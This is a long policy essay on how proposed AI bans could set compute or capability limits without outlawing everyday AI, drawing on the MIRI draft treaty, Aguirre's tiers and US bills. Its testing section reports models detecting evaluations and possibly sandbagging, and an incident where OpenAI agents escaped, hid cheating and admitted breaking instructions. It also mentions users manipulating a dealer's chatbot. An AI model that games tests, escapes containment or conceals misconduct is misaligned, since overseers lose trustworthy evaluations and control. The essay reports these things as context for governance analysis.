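Such a model could still be useful. At the threefold yearly progress that Scher and colleagues assume, developers need about eighteen months to reach the same performance with a fifth of the computation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so by early 2027 a developer might be able to match it within the limit. On Epoch AI's index, that model is roughly halfway between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A replacement trained under the treaty would probably redraft letters well but be clearly worse than the assistants people had in 2026, especially on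 long or difficult tasks. It could be weaker still, because medium-sized runs are allowed to use only techniques on the official whitelist, which might not include the best new ones.

The MIRI draft's limit on post-training is also strict. European law treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model the size of GPT-4, a third is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 70 times what the MIRI draft would allow. MIRI's limit has to be lower because it is meant to stop old models from becoming much more capable, while the EU's threshold is meant to establish who is responsible for a modified model.

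Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every assistant of early 2025, along with several years of successors trained at the same scale. It leaves less room now than it seemed to then, because the computation used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer who used 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 and kept to that trend would reach the limit in late 2026.

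### Why a prohibition has to tighten

Because algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. At the threefold yearly rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls 27-fold in three years. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. To hold capability constant, the authorities would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

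Threefold is a fairly low estimate. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty, and MIRI's *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table below applies three of these rates to MIRI's limit. The last column uses the 16 H100s mentioned earlier because that is also the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. At the start, such a cluster would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

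| Yearly fall in the computation needed | After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Time for a run of that size on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | about four weeks |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | about three days |
| Sixtyfold | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about five minutes |

Progress of sixtyfold a year may well not last three years, but sixfold a year would be enough to bring the prohibition below the level at which inspectors now get involved. The phone-sized model from the first example, at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would then be illegal. Even at threefold a year, the laptop-sized model would be illegal. If the limit keeps falling as algorithms improve, it will eventually prohibit the small language models that many businesses train for everyday purposes, because the same amount of computation could by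 then produce something much stronger.

This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. If the research restriction worked perfectly, the limit could stay at 10²⁴ indefinitely. If it only halved the pace of progress, the limit after three years would have to be about 1.9 × 10²³ instead of 3.7 × 10²², and the laptop-sized model would stay legal. Tighter restrictions on research into general-purpose training methods would therefore let governments allow more ordinary training. Barnett thinks a halt would need some restrictions on research to last more than a few months.

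The training limit would probably not slow the research very much by itself, even though researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computation each took to develop. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips. The sample includes only methods that developers have made public, and the leading companies may have others that took more computation to find.

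A regulator also has to find out how fast methods are improving to know how far to cut the limit. The MIRI draft would partly meet this need by letting inspectors see the code for every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and letting the technical body test the resulting models. If models of the same size kept getting better, either someone would be breaking the research rules or the permitted techniques would have more room for improvement than expected.

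### Revising the number

Laws that only require extra scrutiny need to raise their limits over time, not lower them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ standard as one that should rise so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. If the largest runs double in size every six months, they grow 64-fold in three years, and a limit meant to cover only the largest would have to rise about as fast. Over the same period, the limit in a ban meant to hold capability constant would have to fall 27-fold or more. A government that copied the EU's number into a ban, along with the EU's reasons for updating it, would move the limit in the wrong direction.

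American export controls on supercomputers show how often officials may have to revise such a limit. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to countries such as China, Russia and India. Officials repeatedly raised the limit for military customers, from 2,000 in early 1996 to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 95-fold increase in about six years. They did this largely because ordinary business computers had become as fast as the machines the controls were meant for. In 1999, for example, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

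The revisions were slow and disputed. A 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to review each increase, which Congress later cut to 60. Its auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticised the 2002 increase as poorly justified. Meanwhile, buyers had learned to link many uncontrolled machines into a single fast computer, and in 2006 the government replaced the measure. A FLOP limit could also need replacing if training changed so much that total operations were no longer a useful measure.

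The supercomputer revisions had one political advantage, since each let companies sell more. Cutting a training limit instead restricts companies further. A start-up that planned a legal run in January might find it illegal in June, and investors would have to allow for that risk. Companies would lobby against every cut, often with a sympathetic case, because the products they wanted to train would be no more dangerous than last year's.

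The proposals differ in who could change the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP and a conference at least once a year to review it, on the grounds that dangerous systems would need less and less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a panel of experts that meets regularly, and regulators with the power to act quickly on its advice. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would both have to agree, so either could restore the old, higher limit by withholding approval.

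European experience suggests that giving a regulator the power to revise a limit does not ensure that it will. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ figure when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved, and the Commission can do this without a new law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the limit in the following months. The figure had not changed by July.

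The Commission moved much faster with its own guidelines. Its consultation draft in spring 2025 used 10²² FLOP to identify general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and the final version in July used 10²³. The Commission explained that several small models it had used as examples came from academics and non-profits and did not represent the commercial models it wanted to cover. The change was easy at that stage because nobody had yet planned a business around the lower number.

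A treaty could avoid some of these delays by making the cut automatic. The limit could fall threefold every year, or by less if the technical body found that progress had been slower. Companies would know what to expect, and a government that wanted a higher limit would have to make a convincing case for it instead of just blocking a decision. The risk is that an automatic schedule would also shrink the range of legal everyday models when research restrictions were working and no cut was needed. The measurements from monitored runs would therefore have to be good enough to show when a cut should be reduced or skipped.

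### Whether compute says much about risk

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute limits are a shortsighted way to manage risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her case as being that the relationship between computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation does not always mean more risk. The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and the original GPT-4 gives her argument some support, because a rule based only on FLOP would treat GPT-4, the weaker model, as the more dangerous one.

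In their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure but recommend it as a first filter. They would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do on other evidence. The EU takes roughly this approach. The Commission can place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP under the stricter rules, and its guidelines exclude narrow systems, such as one that only transcribes speech, from the general-purpose category even if trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

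This defence is weaker for a prohibition. If a filter wrongly picks out a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork, but if a ban covers that model, nobody gets to use it. And if a dangerous model falls below the limit, there may be no later test to catch it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* replies that evaluations cannot cover every risk from an advanced system, so they should not be the main test either. That is a good reason to keep a compute limit, but it does not make FLOP a better measure of danger.

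Much of Hooker's objection concerns comparisons between models of different ages. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those with more training compute are usually more capable, so a FLOP limit works reasonably well for them. Regular revision deals with part of the problem, and carve-outs deal with another part by exempting large systems with a limited range of abilities. Neither prevents a developer from legally training an unusually efficient small model before anyone realises how good it is.

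### Learning from a larger model

Distillation lets a small model acquire skills that took far more computation to create. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for an early version of GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training that model on them once would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a run sixty times that size would need no approval.

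Rules and proposals differ on whether the large model's computation should count towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. The European Commission leaves it out. Aguirre's appendices include it, so the distilled model's total includes all the training compute of the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 took a middle position and covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The MIRI draft defines training as optimising an AI's parameters, so on a literal reading the large model's earlier training would not count towards the small model's limit.

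Aguirre's rule closes the loophole but would be hard to apply. A company could prove that it had bought answers from an AI service, but much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and developers often cannot tell which text does. That is partly why the Commission does not count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can access. Counting the larger model's computation would also make little sense under a limit as low as 10²⁴, because any small model that had learned from a current chat assistant would exceed the limit, including one that a bank had trained to sort customers' emails.

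Distillation poses a limited threat to a halt because a student model rarely overtakes its teacher by much. If the best existing models were safe enough to exempt, cheaper models that copied some of their skills would probably be acceptable too, and would be an important source of better everyday tools during a halt. But if an exempted model turned out to have a dangerous skill, distillation could pass that skill on to small models on private computers. A regulator who exempts a large model should therefore consider what others could teach their own models with its answers.

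### Buying capability after training

A developer can also compensate for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer, as OpenAI did with o3, or by picking the best of many answers. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. The second model would fall just within the limit in the MIRI draft. Ansari found no duties tied to inference compute in the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order or Britain's voluntary approach.

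Aguirre proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100 chips. This would restrict very large, very fast systems but would do little to limit long reasoning on a single problem. A system running at the limit could perform 10²² FLOP, his upper estimate for one of o3's puzzle answers, in 100 seconds.

Barnett's reply is more reassuring, at least for models that are weak to begin with. If a model becomes dangerous only after an enormous amount of inference, people can use it dangerously only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. For now, the largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, would need about a week to perform the 10²² FLOP for one such question. A limit on extreme inference would not affect an ordinary user who wants a letter redrafted, because that takes far less compute.

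That week will get shorter if researchers find ways to run models with less compute. The commentary on the MIRI draft therefore says that the draft's research ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms as well as training.

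## Setting a limit on what a system can do

A capability limit restricts systems according to what they can do, however much computation went into them. It can therefore cover a small, unusually efficient model that falls below a compute limit, and leave a huge specialised system alone. A compute limit treats a large weather-forecasting model the same as a model of equal size that writes and runs software. But whoever drafts a capability limit has to say which abilities matter and how officials will find out whether a system has them.

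### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (skill at those tasks). As of March 2025, he thought only humans combined all three to a high degree. He expects that an AI that did so could replace people outright and would be very hard to control.

The appendixes to Keep the Future Human define a strong form of each property. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but image classifiers do not. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks the developers did not specifically train for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself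 several very different games, but image generators do not. Strong intelligence, which Siri lacks, means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier, and each tier has its own duties.

| Tier | Systems covered | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
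| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the authority's approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk; also cybersecurity, controllability, a killswitch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
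| RT-4 | Over Aguirre's compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In RT-1 and RT-2, authorities in every country where people can use the model would have a say.

Aguirre would also hold developers and operators of highly autonomous, general and capable AI strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm the system does even if they took every reasonable precaution. A safe harbour would return them to ordinary liability, under which a victim has to prove fault. He proposes safe harbours for "weak" systems, which perform below human experts at their intended tasks; "narrow" systems, which have a fixed and quite limited range of tasks; and "passive" systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

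A system qualifies for a safe harbour if it lacks any one of the three properties. The developer submits a safety case, and an agency or an accredited auditor approves it. A bank's fraud check, for example, would easily qualify as narrow. A developer can also claim a safe harbour with a credible estimate that the system's computation is at most a tenth of the cap, or with proof that the system is safe. The safe harbours give makers of general assistants a financial reason to leave out one of the three properties.

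### Four systems in the tiers

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It is strong in intelligence because it matches or beats experts at that task. It has little autonomy because it stops once it returns a predicted structure, and it is not general because it can do nothing else. With only one strong property, it falls in RT-1. DeepMind could train a successor without telling anyone, but might need an approved safety case before releasing it. DeepMind could also claim the narrow or the passive safe harbour.

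A robotaxi is strong in autonomy and weak in generality, so its tier depends on how well it drives. It belongs in RT-1 if it drives worse than a professional, but if it drives as well as one, it also counts as strong in intelligence and moves up to RT-2, where its maker must register each training run and pay for independent audits. The safer car therefore gets the heavier duties, and a company that wanted the lighter ones would have to argue that its car drives worse than a professional. Regulators could avoid this by basing the duties of narrow systems on accident records.

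The 2023 version of GPT-4 is general, but Keep the Future Human cites it as an example of a system without strong autonomy or strong intelligence. That puts it in RT-1 with AlphaFold. Hobbyists wrapped GPT-4 in software such as AutoGPT that let it choose its own next steps, but it usually strayed from the goal on long tasks.

The fourth system is a 2026 chat assistant working as an agent. Suppose a user who is moving house asks it to compare removal firms, fill in the forms, email the landlord and the electricity company, and keep a spreadsheet of costs, and she doesn't check on it until it has finished. The assistant is general. It is probably strong in intelligence, since Aguirre counted o3 as strong and the leading assistants of 2026 are better than o3. It also shows strong autonomy, because it works through many steps unsupervised. Together, these three properties put it in RT-3, the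 tier Aguirre meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

RT-3 is formally a licence, but in practice it is close to a ban. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on permitted AI in *Keep the Future Human*, explains that a guarantee should give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can currently prove such guarantees only for simple properties of quite short programs. No developer could offer one for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. An open-weight model could not meet the killswitch rule either, because anyone who downloads it can delete the switch.

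The developer has two ways to argue for RT-2. It could deny that the assistant matches experts across a broad range of tasks. In his main text, Aguirre calls o3 with tools only possibly competitive with experts, and mainly in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. But he wrote that in early 2025, and the argument gets weaker with every release. The argument is also difficult because his tiers set a lower bar than his description of full AGI. The executive summary of *Keep the Future Human* describes full AGI as matching or exceeding top human capability in all three properties, while the RT-3 trigger requires only expert-level skill and unsupervised work.

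The developer could also make the assistant ask permission before every step. This would reduce its autonomy, but the definition includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous, and turning off the permission prompts takes a few seconds. The definition also creates a problem for the plain chat window that people use to redraft letters. If the tier applies to the model, the chat window is in RT-3 too, because it runs on the same weights. If the tier applies to the service, the developer could sell chat under RT-2 and withhold the agent. Drafters who want to protect everyday chat would have to specify that the tier applies to the service. This would work only for models that the developer hosts, and customers who reach the model through a programming interface could still build an agent around it.

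### What lawmakers call superintelligence

Statutory definitions mostly use fewer properties than Aguirre does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibits any system that meets either of two tests. One compares AI with human performance. The other covers systems able to bring about the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The comparison with humans became stricter between the bill's announcement and its introduction.

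| Definition | Skill required | Breadth required | What the definition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, summary of 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans, or easy to modify so that it does | A broad range of domains or tasks | Bans the system |
| The same bill, press release of 23 September 2026 | Exceeds humans | Most domains | Bans the system |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Matches or exceeds humans, works alone for long periods, may modify itself to escape control | Most domains | Tells officials what to study |
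| MIRI draft agreement | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | None stated | States the danger; FLOP limits decide what is illegal |

The earlier wording, from the summary by Sanders and Casar, is the one that could cover today's chat assistants, since "a broad range" might mean ten tasks or a thousand. The summary also includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such performance. This clause sensibly stops a company from building a superintelligence, switching off part of it, and selling the rest, but it also makes a model's legality depend on what other people discover. A commenter on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 LessWrong post, recalls that about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. When they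 published their method, many older models became easier to modify without any change to their weights.

Under the later wording, given in the sponsors' press release and reprinted by Orlando Advocate, a system must now exceed human performance in most domains. The words on easy modification appear in neither the release nor Stan's account of the bill text. Today's assistants are safer under this version, but how safe depends on which humans the court compares them with. Aguirre points out that there is no single human level because people differ so much. By early 2025, leading models scored about 90% on a test of 57 academic subjects. A specialist scores roughly that in one subject, and no individual could do so in all of them. A prosecutor could argue that such a model exceeds any given human in most domains. The defence would compare it with the best specialist in each field and point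 to the long projects it still gets wrong.

Neither Sanders nor Casar seems to want to ban ordinary chatbots, and Tom's Guide describes superintelligence as a theoretical system, unlike today's products. Courts would still have to apply the statute's wording. According to Tom's Guide, the ban also covers acquiring and distributing such systems, so an overly broad definition could reach customers who downloaded a model as well as the company that made it. Specifying whom a system is compared with, for example "the median licensed professional in each of these forty occupations", would remove much of the doubt. Congress would then have to choose the occupations and pay someone to test models against them.

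S. 2938 comes closer to Aguirre's test. Legisletter paraphrases the bill's definition of a superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to get around human control. The agent that organised the house move might meet the first two conditions on a generous reading. Whether it met the third would depend on how much weight officials gave to "potentially". Misclassifying the agent would do less harm under this bill, which, according to the text on congress.wiki, is meant to give Congress test data on which to base later oversight.

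MIRI's definition excludes everyday assistants unless one of them could destroy humanity. It would be useless as the only test in a criminal law, because no laboratory could safely test whether a system had that ability. The draft agreement avoids this problem by using FLOP limits to decide what is illegal. The second test in the Sanders and Casar bill is very similar to MIRI's definition, but the bill makes it an enforceable ban, punishable by prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that a system could overthrow a government even though it had not done so.

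### Complying with the letter

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, written by a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argues against bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because such a rule gives officials nothing to act on until it is too late. The lawyer also expects companies to follow the wording of a loose definition but defeat its purpose, much as multinationals legally avoid most of a tax. She considers an AGI ban that companies "80% avoided" worthless. She notes that the EU's list of prohibited AI practices stops companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them. The penalties are mainly fines, which a rich company can treat as a cost.

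She models her remedy on nuclear controls, which use measurable thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. She wants equally precise thresholds for abilities that come before catastrophe. Her examples are autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception.

One commenter on the post would start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as understanding improves, because waiting for a precise one uses up the time available. Another pointed out that most proposals for a ban already use training compute or chip counts, and the lawyer conceded that her original claim was too sweeping. A third warned that a precise line can be drawn in the wrong place. The former US ban on assault weapons listed models, features and magazine sizes, yet left legal some hunting rifles that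 he considers more powerful and more dangerous. He would prefer a list of forbidden activities plus a catch-all for any new route to superintelligence, backed by leaders who believed in the danger. The lawyer replied that company lawyers work from the text, whatever the politicians believed when they signed it.

Prison sentences like those in the Sanders and Casar bill deal with her complaint about fines, but they make a vague definition a bigger problem. American courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour and can strike down very vague ones. A broad definition with a catch-all is therefore better suited to a licensing agency, which can publish and revise guidance, than to a criminal court. A company that makes an everyday AI product, such as a translation app, can also ask the agency in advance whether it is covered.

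Her analogy has a weak point too. Anyone who weighs 8 kg of plutonium on a good enough scale gets the same answer, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring deception. The closest thing so far is the testing AI companies do under their own safety policies.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both start with a specific harm, such as a biological attack, and identify the ability that would make it much more likely. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating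 whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

Thresholds of this kind do not restrict most everyday AI. A model could translate, redraft letters and sort invoices far better than humans without crossing any of them. But the thresholds omit dangers that nobody has listed, and the companies wrote them to decide when to add safeguards. A government that used them to ban systems would need to be much surer of each result.

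Testing starts with simple questions and moves on to more demanding exercises. For biology, testers may begin with a written exam on laboratory problems, then ask volunteers to plan an attack on paper, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and volunteers with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. For cybersecurity, testers give the model practice networks to break into. All of these tests are substitutes for the real harm, so somebody has to judge what the scores mean.

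Most of this has to wait until the model exists because, as Aguirre notes, more training compute reliably improves only certain well-defined scores. Developers can pause a run and test the half-trained model. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better methods. But a half-trained model has not been through post-training and can look much less able than the finished product. By the time developers do the full tests, the weights exist, so employees can run them and spies can steal them.

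A test can also miss an ability the model has. Testers usually have a few weeks to draw it out, whereas users will have years. A 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that many cheap improvements made after training raised test scores as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold would have. A poor score therefore shows what these testers got from the model, and a better-equipped group might get more.

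Newer models are also harder to test because they often detect that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mentioned this in its answers. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave with customers, and a model that deliberately did badly could appear to be within a capability limit that it actually exceeds. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or examine the network's internal activity, but neither method is yet reliable enough to settle a criminal case.

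Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. According to Axios, over a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped to look for answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their instructions. A law requiring such tests would have to specify where developers may run them and how isolated they must be.

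### Whether tools stay tools

Aguirre's scheme relies on developers being able to build very useful AI that lacks at least one of the three properties. Autonomy is the obvious one to leave out of a general assistant, but researchers have argued for years about whether an assistant built without autonomy would remain that way.

Eric Drexler made the optimistic case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would help engineers build new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, without any single system needing broad goals of its own. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes similar composite systems, which combine AI and ordinary software and which people can monitor. The whole is highly general and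 capable, but no component is close to AGI. The tiers would have to apply to the whole combination, because otherwise a company could divide an agent into five components, register each in RT-1, and sell the assembled product.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a competitor that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. He also argues that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives examples.

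In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a design intended to be highly intelligent without having agency. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Its training would reward accurate explanations, and its developers would give it no goals in the world. It could help scientists directly, or check an agent's proposed action and block it if the estimated chance of harm was too high. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could misuse the system by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers automatically, or by having it design an agent. The design would therefore still need rules about who may connect it to what. Nobody has yet shown that it can compete with ordinary models at full scale.

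Recent products mostly support Gwern's view. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on the customer's behalf, and Deep Research, which carried out long searches and wrote reports. In July it combined the two as ChatGPT agent, in the same app people were using to redraft letters. Coding assistants went from suggesting the next line to editing whole projects and running the results. Aguirre thinks earlier systems had stayed passive largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions, and only partly because their designers intended it.

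This can change quickly, as his arithmetic shows. If a task has 20 steps and each must succeed, a system that is 90% reliable at each step finishes the task about 12% of the time. At 97% it finishes a little over half the time, and at 99% about 82%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore turn a chat model that nobody would trust to work unsupervised into a usable agent, without any change to its design. Autonomy and intelligence are less independent than the tiers imply, and developers who keep improving an RT-2 assistant may end up with an RT-3 system.

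Drexler was at least right that most of these products do a bounded job that a user starts, and stop when it is done. A law could try to keep them that way by limiting how long an agent may run, what it may spend, or which accounts it may use without asking. Under such rules, the person moving house would need a few extra clicks. The rules would be much easier to impose on a hosted service than on an open-weight model, whose users can write their own connecting software, and competitors in countries without such rules would have the advantage Gwern described.

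### Comparing the two kinds of limit

A compute limit is much easier to plan around than a capability limit. A start-up that intends to use 8 × 10²³ FLOP knows before it rents any chips that the training run is below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ for new models, but it cannot know whether the finished model will help a novice make a biological weapon. Over a decade the advantage partly reverses, because a FLOP limit in a ban has to keep falling as methods improve, whereas a capability limit can stay the same.

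Compute limits and capability thresholds both produce false alarms. A compute limit stops harmless large models. Aguirre's RT-4 covers any model over the cap, so a large enough weather model would be illegal unless someone wrote an exception. A well-drafted capability threshold should let that model through, but a loose definition such as "matches humans across a broad range of tasks" could cover the assistants that millions of people already use, which would be a far worse mistake for everyday AI. Requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability adds more false alarms, because uncertain results like Anthropic's in 2025 will count against the model.

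Regulators can foresee what a compute limit will miss more easily than what a capability limit will miss. They know that a compute limit will let through distilled models, unusually efficient ones, and models that make up for modest training with long inference, so they can watch for those. A capability limit misses abilities that testers failed to draw out or never thought to look for, and regulators may learn of them only when somebody uses them.

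A government can use both a compute limit and capability tests. If it bans systems that exceed either limit, it stops more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones. If it bans only systems that exceed both, most everyday AI stays legal, but so do dangerous models trained with little compute. It is probably better to use each where it works best, with a compute limit for deciding what developers may train and capability tests for deciding what they may release and with which functions. A developer could then spend a lot of money on a legal training run and produce a model that fails the tests, so the law would need to specify what happens to the weights. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate.

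## Sorting everyday applications into permitted and restricted

FLOP limits and capability thresholds rarely refer to specific products, such as a bank's fraud check, a hospital's scan reader or an app that books train tickets, so the officials who apply them have to work out where each product falls. Six questions settle most cases. The numbers in them come from the MIRI draft agreement, the strictest of the detailed proposals.

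1. Is the model already trained? If it predates the cut-off date, an existing-model exemption keeps the current version in use, and the other questions decide whether it can have a successor.
2. How much computation would a successor need? Below 10²² FLOP, nobody has to ask permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ the developer needs approval, and above 10²⁴ training is illegal without a carve-out.
3. Is its range of tasks fixed? A system that can do only one job is a good candidate for a carve-out, or for Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems.
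4. Does it act without a person? If so, the official looks at what it can affect and who can stop it.
5. Does it depend on a larger general-purpose model? If so, the official goes back to the first question and asks about the larger model.
6. Does it carry a specific hazard, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack? If so, it needs its own check, whatever the other answers were.

A bank's fraud check is easy to classify as permitted. The current version already exists, a successor would need very little computation, it only scores payments, and it usually runs on a small model of the bank's own. It can block a card without human involvement, but a phone call reverses the block, and autonomy matters much less in a system that can do only one thing.

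The third question is harder than it looks, because companies describe a product by the job they sell it for. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in California had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website to answer questions about cars. Visitors soon got it to write computer code and agree to sell them a new SUV for a dollar. An official should therefore ask what a system does when somebody tries to use it for something else. Some systems, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, will still do only the job they were built for.

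### How much computation specialised systems need

Most specialised systems take so little computation to train that no proposed limit would affect them. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on the dangers of low-compute AI, estimates that training a recommendation system on a standard advertising benchmark takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is at most a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's inspectors would get involved. RoseTTAFold, an open-source program for predicting protein shapes, was trained on eight chips for four weeks at a cost of about $10,000, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

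Published figures for the compute used to train AI models that read medical scans are scarce. The nearest substitute is *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026), which estimates the training compute of several research models that generate microscope images of cells. A diagnostic product does a different job, but ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that many medical researchers have adapted, takes a similar amount of compute to train.

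The table's figures for AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and NLLB-200 are rough calculations based on the developers' published training times and the assumption that the chips ran at half their top speed.

| System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-microscopy models | Generating cell images | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| ResNet-50 | Recognising images | about 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Recommendation model on an advertising benchmark | Predicting clicks | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
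| Google's original Transformer (2017) | Translation | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-large (2018) | Sorting and filtering text | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| RoseTTAFold | Protein structure | at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | about 4 × 10²¹ |
| Whisper large (2022) | Speech recognition | up to 4 × 10²¹ |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather forecasts | about 10²² |
| NLLB-200 (2022) | Translation among 200 languages | about 3 × 10²² |

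Weather forecasting and large-scale translation are at or just above the threshold for requiring approval. So is newer speech recognition, because OpenAI trained the 2023 version of Whisper on about seven times as much audio as the original. A weather service that wanted to retrain GraphCast might have to show its code to American and Chinese inspectors. GraphCast's training data is a public archive of past weather, so the service would have few secrets to protect, and delay would probably be the main drawback.

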